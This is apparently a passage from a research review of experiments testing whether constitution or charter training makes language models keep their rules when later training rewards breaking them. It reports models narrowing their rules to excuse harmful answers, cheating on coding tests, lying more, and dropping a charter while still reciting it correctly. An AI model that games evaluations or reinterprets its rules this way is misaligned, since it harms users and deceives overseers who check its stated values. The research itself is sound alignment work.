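| Original model | 82 | 92 |
| Constitution-trained models | 51–71 | 85–91 |
| Original model, constitution rewarded elsewhere | 67 | not tested |
| Constitution-trained models, constitution rewarded elsewhere | 16–32 | 57–73 |

Constitution training slowed the change but did not prevent it. Rewarding the model for following the constitution elsewhere slowed it further, but by the end the model still gave harmful answers to most disguised requests.

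The text of the rule against harm made no measurable difference to the slowdown. The researchers trained another model on the bare constitution with that rule removed. After 60 steps it gave harmful answers to 59 percent of the disguised requests, well within the range for the models that had the rule. It had also refused just as reliably beforehand. The original model already refused plainly worded harmful requests, and constitution training of any kind seems to have made it more careful with disguised ones.

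### Arguing that the rule does not apply

The constitution-trained models did reason differently before giving a harmful answer. By the end of training, they argued in 92 percent of these cases that their rules did not cover the request, for instance because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original model made that argument in 34 percent of cases and often gave no justification.

In one example, a request concerned stolen credit cards. The assigned model cited the right rule, the one against serious harm, but read it more narrowly than its text allows. It decided that it could answer because the crime was not lethal, although the rule also covers crimes that injure others and applies regardless of how a request is worded.

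If this reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, the model still represents and consults the rule but no longer follows it. Similarly, someone who claims a family holiday as a business expense has to know the tax rule to choose a suitable excuse. An observer who checked only whether this person knew the rule, or thought about it before filing, would find nothing wrong.

The model may instead have learned to talk about its rules without ever depending on them. During context distillation, the researchers instructed the model to refer explicitly to the relevant parts of the constitution, and the student trained on the resulting reasoning. It could have learned a routine of mentioning a rule, commenting on it and then answering. If so, the new reward would change the answer, and the comment would change to match.

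Part of the gap between 92 and 34 percent comes from the constitution-trained models discussing the issue more often. They called the request harmful or considered whether to answer it before about 86 percent of their seriously harmful answers, compared with 24 percent for the original model. But among just those answers, the constitution-trained models were also much more likely to excuse answering by narrowing the rule. They did so about 72 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for the original model.

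In another test, after 60 training steps, the researchers made the models begin their reasoning either by checking the request against the constitution or by restating the problem. In 677 of 3,458 comparisons, the model refused after one opening and answered after the other. The refusal followed the constitution opening in 524 of these and the restatement in 153. Some differences would arise by chance, but the imbalance suggests that thinking about the constitution still made the models more likely to refuse. The effect was far too small to undo the training, and putting the whole constitution back in the prompt didn't undo it either.

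I think the evidence favors a mixture of the two readings. The constitution has some influence on the answer, but much of the model's discussion of rules could be a learned habit. A sharper test would be to delete the excuse from the reasoning and let the model continue. If it then refused, that would show the excuse had affected its answer.

### Rewarding cheating on coding tasks

The other experiment rewarded the models for cheating on coding tasks, which broke the rule against gaming evaluations. Khursheed and colleagues then tested them on new tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that a model can pass only by cheating. On one set, the original model's cheating rose from 3 to 38 percent. The assigned model reached 52 percent and the value-grounded model 13 percent. (The researchers did not run this experiment on the bare model.)

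They also tried rewarding the rule at the same time. Answers to questions about the constitution, including questions about gaming a metric, now made up about a quarter of the text the models generated in training, and the constitution grader scored these answers. The models did not cheat any less on the coding tasks.

The results were better on tasks unlike the training. In these written tasks, the measure of success was flawed, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful". The constitution-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same coding training. The constitution questions also seemed to help here. The two models cheated on 26 and 24 percent of the written tasks when the training mix included those questions, and on 37 percent each when it included ordinary chat instead.

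The models therefore behaved as if they had learned an exception for coding. A model that follows "never game an evaluation" and one that follows "never game an evaluation, except in code" give the same answers in conversation, so rewarding good conversational answers can't remove the exception. Training would probably need to include coding tasks that reward honest failure.

The results for honesty were similar. After training on harmful answers, the original model lied more on a separate test of factual questions, while the constitution-trained models lied barely more than before. But all the models took harmful actions more often in the agentic scenarios, so some harmful behavior did spread beyond the training task.

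### Whether the stated reason helped

The three versions of the constitution were about equally robust. After 60 steps of rewards for harmful answers, the models' average rates were between 55 and 64 percent, and all three models rationalized breaking their rules about equally often. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that explaining a specification's values made models less likely to reinterpret its rules to justify harm.

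The two results may be compatible. Li and colleagues measured how models behaved after training that supported the specification, whereas here training rewarded breaking it. A reason can help a model choose between readings of a rule when nothing else favors either one, but have little effect when training rewards one of them.

The value-grounded constitution also gave an odd reason for avoiding harm, which was mostly about America's reputation and only secondarily about the people at risk. Explaining directly why the victims matter might have worked better.

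The evidence that the motivation made little difference to cheating is weak. Khursheed and colleagues say that the assigned and value-grounded models differed no more than repeated runs of the same model did. But the averages of 52 and 13 percent come from two and three runs, too few to rule out a large effect. The training on each constitution was also done only once, so even a reliable difference between the models might not have come from the constitutions.

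The preference for American companies often faded during later training, even when nothing in that training rewarded a different preference, while the preference for the listed cheeses mostly lasted. That is surprising if the value-grounded model derived its cheese preference from a pro-American value. It may have learned the two as separate facts about itself, along with a sentence connecting them.

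All of these results come from one fairly small model, and the researchers trained small add-ons to it instead of changing all its weights. The rewards were deliberately artificial. Half of the prompts in the harmful-answer experiment used the disguise, and the model could cheat in every coding environment. Accidental rewards in ordinary training would be rarer and less consistent, which should make violations harder to learn. But commercial models go through far more reinforcement learning than the 50 to 120 steps used here.

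### A few examples against many documents

A small number of bad training examples can also make a model break its rules, even without rewards. In the dispatcher experiment by Baines and colleagues, a model trained on documents about a charter mostly stopped following it when 164 fine-tuning examples, 2 percent of the total, favored profit. The researchers also ran versions with unrelated documents and with examples that favored the charter. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter in each version when the charter and profit conflicted.

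| Fine-tuning examples | After charter documents (%) | After unrelated documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All fit both motives | 90 | 37 |
| 2 percent favor profit | 13 | 5 |
| 2 percent favor the charter | 92 | 77 |

The right-hand column may explain why so few examples had such a large effect. A model that had read nothing about the charter went from 37 to 77 percent after 164 examples that all favored it. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives, so they gave the model no information about what to do when the two conflict. The only direct evidence on that question was therefore in the 164 examples, which made up two percent of the data.

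Training on a billion tokens of documents instead of 190 million hardly helped. The model followed the charter 17 percent of the time after the same conflicting examples. The effect of documents about profit lasted somewhat better. The model trained on them chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time before the examples that favored the charter and 46 percent of the time after them.

The model retained what it had learned despite the conflicting examples. Baines and colleagues quizzed it on the charter's seven clauses, asked how it would pick a crew, and posed everyday questions that set a fairness rule against a cheaper option. It scored almost the same as the model trained without conflicting examples, so a developer who only talked to the two models could hardly have told them apart.

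The charter kept some influence on the model's choices. Before training on the conflicting examples, the model followed the charter about equally often no matter how much more the charter's choice of crew cost. Afterwards, it followed the charter less often as the extra cost rose. It had come to weigh the charter against cost, which the charter never mentions.

Reminders had little effect here too. A different model, Gemma-3-27B, did not follow the charter noticeably more often when prompted to follow it by name, though it did when the prompt included the full rules. Most of these results come from one training run per condition, but the effect of conflicting examples appeared in three models of different sizes.

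### A belief that does not guide later learning

The reward-hacking experiment by Jose and Stastny tested whether the model had absorbed the documents' claim that cheating on tests helps developers. If it had, learning to cheat should not have made it worse in other ways.

The trained model had absorbed the claim by ordinary standards. Jose and Stastny used eleven tests, most of them adapted from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which had found that synthetic documents often, but not always, implant genuine beliefs. Some tests asked about cheating directly, while others gave the model tasks where the belief mattered only indirectly. In one test, the prompt warned the model that it had just trained on something false and told it to answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the belief over four turns. The trained model expressed the belief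 more often than the original model in every test, and it judged examples of its own cheating more favorably.

The researchers then rewarded both models for cheating on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. They measured misalignment with eight scores from an automated audit and two workplace scenarios. In one of those scenarios, the documents alone had raised misconduct from about zero to about 90 percent, which would distort the comparison. These are the average scores without it:

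| Model | Before learning to cheat | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.3-70B | 0.265 | 0.298 |
| Trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 |

Learning to cheat raised the score about four times as much in the model that approved of cheating. Training on a version of the problems without loopholes raised that model's score only to 0.334, so most of the increase came from the cheating. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's association between cheating and misalignment, and that this outweighed any protective effect.

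Another possible explanation is that the behavior praised in the documents differed slightly from the behavior rewarded in training. The sample document that Jose and Stastny print, a fictional magazine article from 2035, praises AI systems that find loopholes and tell their developers about them. Training rewarded the model for passing the tests, whether or not it reported anything. A model that cheats silently does not meet the article's standard for good behavior. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that documents about the specific forms of cheating might have worked better.

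This explanation doesn't fully account for the result. The model also approved of its own cheating when the researchers showed it examples beforehand, yet learning to cheat still made it worse.
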